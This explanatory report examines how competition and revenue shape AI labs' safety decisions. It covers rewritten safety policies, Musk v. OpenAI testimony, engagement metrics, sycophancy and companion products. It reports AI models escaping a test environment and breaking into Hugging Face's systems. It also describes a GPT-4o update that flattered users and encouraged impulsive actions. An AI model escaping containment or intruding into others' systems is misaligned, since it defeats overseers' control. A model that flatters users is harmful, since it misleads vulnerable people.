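In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a locked-down test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have been dangerous enough that OpenAI's own rules required it to pause their development.

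By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A lab that rewrites a rule just as it starts to apply may be trying to escape the rule, or may have learned that the rule was inadequate. OpenAI also paused some training that summer, so it is less likely that the company only wanted to avoid the cost of its rules.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

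Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If the company couldn't put those measures in place in time, it would have to pause. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people had thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protections. The first version, from 2023, allowed this only in an extreme emergency, but Anthropic broadened the exception in the second. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with weaker protections and strengthens them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

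Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including classifiers and security measures against biological and chemical weapons risks, but weakened its promises for future models. For instance, it now recommends that the whole industry protect models from theft by foreign governments, rather than committing to do so alone.

Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said the old policy gave it an incentive to decide that a model hadn't crossed a danger threshold, because admitting that it had could force a very expensive upgrade or a pause.

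That incentive was becoming a practical problem. Under the old rules, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this level, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, at which AI would double the rate of AI progress. Anthropic did publish a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, although its policy hadn't required one.

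Anthropic had made smaller changes before. In May 2025, about a week before it released its first model under its stricter security standard, it decided that the standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It called this a minor revision. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed a set of tests three days late, and it extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. It wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, so the longer interval may have improved testing.

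Williams and Freund accept most of Anthropic's reasoning. They doubt that it would ever have paused, and think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also welcome its new Risk Reports, in which it must explain every few months why it is going ahead despite the dangers. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other labs will use the change as an excuse. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

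Twelve days before publishing version 3.0, Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round that valued it at $380 billion. Anthropic (2026) and GIC (2026), the Singaporean fund that led the round with the investment firm Coatue, both said the money would pay for frontier research, product development and more infrastructure.

The timing doesn't show that investors asked for the change. Anthropic must have been working on a comprehensive rewrite well before it closed the round, and a company with $30 billion of new money could have afforded to pause for a while. The round may have made the company less dependent on any single release. But investors who valued Anthropic at $380 billion probably expected rapid growth, which a long pause would have endangered. Amodei made his remark about the pressure to survive economically in the same month.

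A pause would also have been expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used about $6.5 billion of computing, or roughly $1.1 billion a month, for purposes other than serving customers. During a pause it would have had to keep paying for most of that capacity while its rivals released better models.

Williams and Freund write that Anthropic had concluded that meeting some of its old commitments alone would be "prohibitively costly". Its policy also promises to match a competitor's more effective protections only if it can do so at a similar cost. Anthropic therefore weighed expense when it decided how much safety to promise, though it is unclear how much of that expense was money and how much was the risk of falling behind competitors. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, which would have made later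 budget cuts easier to see.

### What witnesses said in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its charitable purpose to become a profit-making company. When the case reached a federal court in Oakland in spring 2026, former insiders testified about how OpenAI released its models. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes that Musk, whose own AI company competes with OpenAI, could benefit from hindering it. His lawyers used several witnesses' criticisms to attack the credibility of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

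Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, said Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said the model posed no great danger, but OpenAI needed reliable procedures before its technology became more powerful. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the incident was one reason OpenAI's nonprofit board briefly fired Altman in November 2023.

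Murati testified about another attempt to avoid the same review. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her saying that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. Futurism says he told her this "incorrectly", which leaves open the possibility that he was mistaken.

Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo when he questioned David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organisations whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. According to Piedmont Exedra, the lawyer asked Schizer to assume that the allegation was true. Schizer said no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, but his answer is not evidence that the conduct occurred.

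Campbell agreed under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI took a better approach to safety than Musk's xAI. According to TechCrunch, she also accepted that building advanced AI probably required a lot of money. Piedmont Exedra quotes her as saying that the computing power for commercial products was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The last two statements could both be true if OpenAI could have served its mission without selling products on such a scale.

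Tasha McCauley, a member of the board that fired Altman, said she had at first believed OpenAI's structure would help it resist pressure from investors. The board fired him while investors were offering to buy employees' shares. Staff sided with Altman, Microsoft worked to restore him, and the board reinstated him. Employees who hoped to sell their shares had a financial reason to want him back, although many may have supported him anyway. The episode suggests that money could affect who makes release decisions, but no witness said the share sale affected a launch date.

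Fortune (2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. It didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes the testimony about safety reviews.

### Where the evidence shows haste or a motive

| Case | Evidence of haste | Evidence of a motive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Strong: OpenAI's own representative called the timing "squeezed" | A fixed launch date, for unknown reasons |
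| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Strong: eight people, though automation may explain part of the change | News reports point to rivals |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Clear for the late report, unclear for the tests | Outside experts point to rivals |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | None beyond the missing report | None |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals, 2025 | Does not apply | Rivals, in OpenAI's own words |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge, 2026 | Does not apply | Rivals, in Anthropic's own words, and cost |
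| GPT-4 in India and the disputed legal advice | Missed or disputed reviews, not necessarily haste | None given in the testimony |

None of these cases shows a lab releasing a model early because it was running out of cash. Companies that explained why they loosened a rule cited competitors. Competition is a more respectable reason than pleasing investors, so we can't assume it was the only one. But financial need doesn't easily explain Google's late report, and Anthropic dropped its pledge just after raising more money than ever before.

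Anthropic's case is still the most direct evidence that cost affects safety rules, because the company considered some of its earlier commitments too expensive to meet alone. If rivals had accepted the same limits, Anthropic would have had less to lose by keeping them. More money from investors would not have removed this disadvantage, and the company would have had to deliver more growth in return.

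## Engagement metrics and the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had warned that the new version felt wrong, but OpenAI launched it because users in a trial liked it. Employees later told reporters that those users had also come back more often. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to prefer the flattering version, whether or not anyone chose it for that reason.

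### From launch to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it combined several changes, including fresher data, new ways of learning from users' feedback and changes to ChatGPT's memory. Together they made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The model also encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled users' anger and doubts.

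OpenAI had run automated tests of the updated model's skills, such as maths and coding, and safety tests, mostly of whether it would help with deliberate misuse. Experienced staff had talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but mostly worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

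OpenAI gave favourable metrics more weight than the impressions of a few experts. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI admitted that launching the update was "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither account mentions revenue, but the longer one lists "usage patterns" among the things OpenAI's A/B tests measure.

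### How training on approval produces flattery

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

User ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often means something went wrong. But people may give a thumbs-up because an answer is right or because it pleases them, and the training process can't distinguish between the two. As Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains, a model can learn to exploit quirks in the people judging it instead of giving better answers.

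Suppose an honest answer scores 9 for quality and 6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 for quality and 9 for approval. If approval counts for 30 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 8.1 to 6.9. If developers then make three changes that each add 10 percentage points to the weight of approval, it counts for 60 percent and the flattering answer wins by 7.8 to 7.2. Any one of these changes alone would leave the honest answer ahead, but all three together would teach the model to flatter.

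OpenAI's early explanation was that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured whether users liked the answers.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to a broader shift at OpenAI towards training on users' one-click feedback instead of professional evaluations. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. People involved in the training told Schechner and colleagues that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to this data. Early versions trained heavily on it had improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff warned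 that relying too much on the data could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using it because it worked so well with users.

### The version that brought users back

In early 2023, OpenAI hired a company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said the decision was controversial because researchers asked why it mattered whether people used the product. His account appears in Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engagement metrics measure how often or how long people use a product, and by April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important one at OpenAI.

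Engineers built many versions of the April update and chose a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too prone to keeping conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review, but the employees' version suggests OpenAI had a clearer warning than it admitted.

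The employees didn't say how much HH had increased return visits, or that anyone approved it to raise revenue. Users preferred its answers and also came back more often, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's leaders chose it to please users or to increase growth.

The rollback shows that OpenAI would give up a version that had done well on its engagement metrics. But the company also had a business reason to withdraw HH, because many of its most vocal users were mocking the flattery in public. It went back to GG, an update from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

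In March, Altman and other leaders had already received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The New York Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases.

OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15 percent, or about 1.2 million, seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These figures don't show how many people the chatbot harmed, because some of these users would have been ill or lonely anyway.

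### Experiments on flattery

People seem to prefer a model that takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time on average.

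The researchers then ran two randomised experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI answer that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed either to justify their behaviour or to condemn it. The table compares people who received the flattering answers with those who received the critical ones.

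| Participants' own ratings | Imagined dispute | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model's ability | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's honesty and goodwill | 6% higher | 9% higher |
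| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues published a version of their study in *Science*. Its three experiments, with 2,405 participants, confirmed that even one conversation could affect people's judgment. They argued that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to use their products.

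The experiments don't show that flattery keeps customers for months. Participants said they would use the model again, but the researchers didn't check whether they did. People may also tire of constant praise, as some ChatGPT users did within days of the April update. The reported return rates for HH partly fill this gap because they measure what users did, but OpenAI hasn't published the data.

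The comparison may also exaggerate the appeal of flattery. In the experiment with real conflicts, the critical model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may just have disliked being scolded. A third group talking to a balanced model would have shown how much of the difference came from resenting criticism rather than enjoying flattery.

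### A month of daily ChatGPT use

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already studied whether heavy use of ChatGPT harms people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. At the end, they measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

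An early version of the paper reported that voice conversations made people less lonely and less dependent than text conversations did, at least with moderate use. The revised abstract reports no significant effects from any assigned condition. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

Heavy use may have made these people lonelier, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random but not its length, so they can't tell which. They also had no comparison group of people who didn't use a chatbot. Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*. To settle the question, researchers could randomly limit how long some people use the chatbot and see whether they fare better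 than the rest.

The early version also found that people spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 5.6 minutes with the neutral one and 4.4 minutes with text. A company may therefore be able to increase use by changing a chatbot's manner. However, time spent with the two voices differed by only about half a minute, and the comparison with text is less useful because people speak and type at different speeds.

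Even if the cause of these findings remains uncertain, they matter for engagement metrics because someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours out of dependence looks like a highly satisfied customer in the usage data. A company that trains its model to bring people back needs another measure of whether they benefit from returning.

### GPT-5 and the demand for a friendlier model

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. In October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A company trying only to maximise time spent in ChatGPT would have had little reason to make these changes.

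OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, which set off what Platformer described as the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, possibly out of respect for what adults wanted, fear of cancellations, or both. The episode shows at least that reducing flattery had a commercial cost, and that customers as well as investors can press a lab to accept a less safe model.

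In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. According to four employees who described his message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". He announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again and that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it.

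A target for daily users rewards anything that makes people return every day. OpenAI could meet it by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate, but users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT would also help. The target doesn't directly reward long conversations, because someone who asks one question each morning counts as much as someone who talks to ChatGPT all night.

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told The New York Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. Return rates are a reasonable way to judge most products, but they would be high for both a useful chatbot and one that makes people dependent.

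On 1 December 2025, Altman went further and declared a "code red". Google had released Gemini 3 the month before, and he told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. AP reports that they were to make it faster, more reliable and more personal. Schechner and colleagues add that he asked for "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the method's popularity with users. One person who had worked on the model said it had produced a "wow" increase in daily users, but gave no figure.

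AP says OpenAI didn't immediately respond to questions about the memo. Turley said publicly that the team wanted ChatGPT to feel "more intuitive and personal", according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. A lab can learn from users' choices without producing flattery if it also tests for flattery and gives enough weight to accuracy. The memo shows that OpenAI returned to a method with known risks when it feared losing users to Google, though it had promised in May to run such tests and so may not have been about to repeat its mistake.

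### When more use makes more money

A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly price costs a lab more the more she chats. Suppose she pays $20 a month and her answers cost $4 to produce, which leaves the lab $16. If 10 percent of such subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts ten months and brings in $160 after those costs. If a more flattering model doubles her use, the lab keeps only $12 a month. To make more than $160, it then needs the average subscription to last more than 13 months, which means fewer than 7.5 percent of subscribers can cancel each month.

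Longer conversations are therefore worth paying for only if they lead people to start or keep a subscription. Before ChatGPT had advertisements, free users who chatted more added to OpenAI's losses unless some of them later subscribed. The company could still gain indirectly, because investors pay more for shares in a company whose audience is growing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe OpenAI as under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and raise billions of dollars more. That is the reporters' judgment, however, and Turley's and Altman's warnings to staff were mainly about competitors.

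Advertising can give a lab a financial incentive to get free users to send more messages. Suppose 100 messages cost a lab $1 to answer. Without advertisements, a free user who goes from 100 messages to 200 doubles the lab's loss from $1 to $2. If the lab earns $2 from advertisements for every 100 messages, the same increase doubles its profit from $1 to $2. Most ChatGPT users don't pay, so this incentive applies to most of its audience.

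ChatGPT had no advertisements in 2025, so that incentive can't directly explain the April update. Conversations also differ in value, since advertisers would probably pay more to reach someone choosing a washing machine than someone discussing a divorce. But OpenAI now has a stronger reason to bring free users back often, and a friendly or flattering manner is one way to do it.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman's "code red" memo also delayed the advertising plans. OpenAI seems to have cared more at that moment about keeping its users than about earning money from them quickly. The delay was short, as ChatGPT was showing ads by February 2026, and a larger audience would make those ads more valuable. Even so, the decision fits competitive pressure better than a cash shortage, which would more likely have led OpenAI to bring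 the plans forward.

Anthropic has said it won't put advertisements in Claude, which removes one reason to prolong conversations. The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic relies mainly on usage-based sales. Those sales also reward heavier use, but a business that pays for each answer has good reason to notice when long, flattering replies raise its bill without improving the work.

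Anthropic also developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI made one part of its launch process. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 was among the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, and even the least sycophantic of them validated users far more often than people did, according to The Decoder. The 11 also included free models that anyone can download and run. A lab that doesn't sell advertisements or set a target for daily users can still produce a flattering model by training it on answers that people like.

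## Sexual content and companion personas as a source of revenue

Selling erotic conversations or companion personas (chatbot characters designed for friendship, romance or sex) is a deliberate decision, whereas a lab can make a model flattering by accident, as OpenAI did. Many people want these products, so a lab that needs money has an obvious reason to offer them. xAI and OpenAI were both losing billions of dollars a year. xAI began selling romantic characters in 2025, while OpenAI promised erotica for adults and then shelved the plan. Meta was highly profitable, yet its internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

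### What companion products earn

About 29 million people actively use chatbots made for romantic or sexual bonding, according to research by Zilan Qian of Oxford University's China Policy Lab. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) notes that this figure excludes users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and people who use ordinary chatbots for romance. Qian thought OpenAI was earning little from subscriptions, so erotic content "will bring them quick money".

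The revenue might still be small for OpenAI. If a tenth of those 29 million people took out new ChatGPT subscriptions at $20 a month, they would pay about $700 million a year, equal to 5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. If all of them did, they would pay about $7 billion a year, equal to a third of its 2025 operating loss.

Companies that sell sexual content say demand is strong, but they publish few figures. Justin Maier, who co-founded the AI art platform Civitai, said his company had seen "a lot of interest in mature content" and allowed it because it helped the whole site grow. He had a product to promote, but Civitai's later experience supports his claim. In 2025, under pressure from credit card processors and a new US law against nonconsensual images, Civitai blocked users from making deepfakes of real people, and engagement dropped. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion service Nomi.ai,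 declined to guess how many of his customers have erotic conversations.

The best figures from a frontier lab come from SpaceX, xAI's parent, which had to describe its business to investors before it listed. WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that it had 1.9 million paying Grok subscribers at the end of March 2026. Combined subscription revenue from Grok and the social network X rose by $365 million in 2025. SpaceX didn't say how many people subscribed for the companions, and many surely wanted Grok for other things.

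Grok subscriptions would bring in $684 million a year if every subscriber paid $30 a month. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Companions could help xAI attract customers, but they could pay for only a small part of its data centres.

### xAI's companions and the undressing scandal

xAI introduced two animated characters for paying Grok subscribers in July 2025, as Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* (2025) reports. Ani, a young woman drawn in the style of Japanese animation, was there to be romanced, and Rudy was a foul-mouthed red panda. A post about the launch said they came with SuperGrok, a plan that cost $30 a month at the time, according to Willison (2025).

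TBPN Digest's *Steelmanning xAI's Grok NSFW anime mode* (2025) makes the financial case for the characters. Rival labs already earned money from subscriptions, programming tools or advertising, while xAI had a huge cluster of chips to pay for and needed a profitable product. The larger labs had avoided sexual companions for ethical and reputational reasons, so xAI would face little competition from them. This is a commentator's reasoning, which nobody at xAI has confirmed.

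Grok also has a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice conversations. xAI restricts them by age and has added safeguards and paywalls since their release, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. A paywall keeps some people from misusing a feature, but the company also earns money from those who continue.

In late 2025 and early 2026, sexualised images made with Grok spread across X. They showed women, and sometimes children, in underwear or revealing bikinis, or in degrading poses. One group of researchers estimated that there were about 3 million such images, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Elon Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

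In January xAI said it had begun blocking requests for sexualised images of real people. These limits reduced the number of abusive images but didn't eliminate them. In February, Reuters found that Grok would still sexualise pictures of people even when the user said those people hadn't consented. In April, NBC News found that Grok was still publicly producing sexualised images, including some of actors and pop stars.

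By then, authorities in Canada, Britain, Brazil, California, Ireland and France were investigating. French prosecutors were looking into alleged complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, and Musk ignored a summons for questioning. American lawmakers had demanded that Apple and Google remove Grok and X from their app stores. SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries, and said this had happened before.

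SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for possible losses in court. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) presents the reserve as a result of the scandal, but WIRED says only that some of it could relate to complaints about Grok. Advertising sales at SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026, which the company blamed on an overhaul of its tools for advertisers. The scandal may also have contributed, since SpaceX listed a backlash from advertisers among the risks of Grok's looser modes.

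Musk stuck with sexual content despite these costs. In March 2026, while several investigations were under way, he said that Grok's image generator allowed anything allowed in an R-rated film.

### OpenAI's promise of erotica for adults

Sam Altman had earlier cited the lack of sexual characters in ChatGPT as evidence of restraint. In August 2025 the podcaster Cleo Abram asked him to name a decision that was better for the world than for winning the AI race. He said OpenAI could do things that would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goals. When Abram pressed him for an example, he said, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." She suggested such a character would increase the time people spent in ChatGPT, and he replied, "Apparently, it does," according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*.

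On 14 October he announced that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from December. This didn't strictly contradict his August statement, because erotic text is different from an animated girlfriend. Futurism's *A Company of Integrity* (2025) quotes developer guidelines from earlier in October, in which OpenAI promised to support "mature (18+) experiences" once age checks were ready.

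The post surprised Altman's staff, according to *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on users' wellbeing. The Journal also reported that Altman had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

OpenAI's talks with investors offer further evidence of a commercial motive. In August 2025 the company introduced restrictions that made it harder for teenagers to discuss suicide or sexual content with ChatGPT. In November it told investors that time spent in the app had since fallen slightly, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Will Support Adult Content In December*. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (2025) names Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, as the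 speaker and concludes that the company believed its content rules were reducing use.

Any fall must have been small, because people spent 17 minutes a day in ChatGPT's app in November 2025, about 6 percent more than in March, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. OpenAI might still have cared about a small fall, because it expected its paying subscribers to grow from 35 million in July 2025, about 5 percent of its users, to at least 220 million by 2030. It would need to give many more people a reason to pay, and erotica was one possible reason.

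### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

OpenAI first delayed adult mode on 11 December 2025, when Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that it would arrive in the first quarter of 2026 (Peters, 2025, *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026*). She said the company wanted to improve its age prediction before launching it. Age prediction estimates whether someone is under 18 from signs such as how they use ChatGPT, so that most adults don't have to show identification.

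When OpenAI briefed its wellbeing council in January, the members unanimously objected to the plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. They argued that these could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. The council could only advise. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the group, had said that the company remained responsible for its decisions.

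Some OpenAI employees had the same worries. According to NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*, internal documents warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and chatbots replacing human relationships. A spokesperson said OpenAI planned to allow only text, closer to "smut" than pornography, and was training its models to discourage users from forming exclusive bonds with them.

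Age prediction was still unreliable. At one stage of testing, it misclassified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate it would have misclassified about 12 million of them. Even if only a small fraction of those had sought out erotica, that would have been a large number of children.

OpenAI could reduce that number by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but it would also misclassify more adults. If stricter settings let through only 2 percent of minors but flagged 10 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million adult users, about 80 million adults would have to prove their age or accept a version made for teenagers, and some would leave. A company that improves its age gate can therefore lose users, even when the product is meant to attract them.

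OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material. When engineers retrained them on data that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, without setting a new date, saying it wanted to focus on other products. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed that the model was "on hold" and said it would first study the long-term effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment, according to Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026). A former senior employee told the Financial Times that the project was part of the reason they left.

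The report also cited two people familiar with the matter who said some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". These investors were more interested in combining ChatGPT with programming tools that businesses would pay for. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were reportedly decisive.

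Suppose adult mode brought in the $700 million a year from the earlier example, and investors valued those extra sales at ten times their annual amount. The feature would add $7 billion to OpenAI's value. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a scandal that reduced its value by 1 percent would cost them about $8.5 billion, more than the feature had added. A start-up that sells only companions has no larger business to protect, which may be why small companies supply most of this market.

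Gus Hurwitz, a technology policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios (*What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means*, 2026) that he would see OpenAI's withdrawal of erotica first as "a pure business decision". OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, and he thought it was a bad time to alarm investors with legal or political uncertainty. In the same week, OpenAI also closed Sora, its video app, and scaled back shopping in ChatGPT, so safety was probably not the only reason it dropped erotica.

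OpenAI had both financial and safety reasons for holding back adult mode. The first delay was about age prediction, the council objected on safety grounds, and some employees raised similar concerns. But the council's unanimous vote in January hadn't stopped the project. By late March, investors had also objected, and OpenAI wanted to build other products. Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

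### Lawsuits and new rules

OpenAI's legal risk grew while it worked on adult mode. By March 2026 it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. The best known concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025. His family says ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times. OpenAI blamed "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of the product.

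These cases would have made a sexual ChatGPT harder to defend in court, even though they weren't about erotica. If another teenager died, this time after an erotic relationship with the chatbot, the family's lawyers could point out that OpenAI's own advisers had predicted it.

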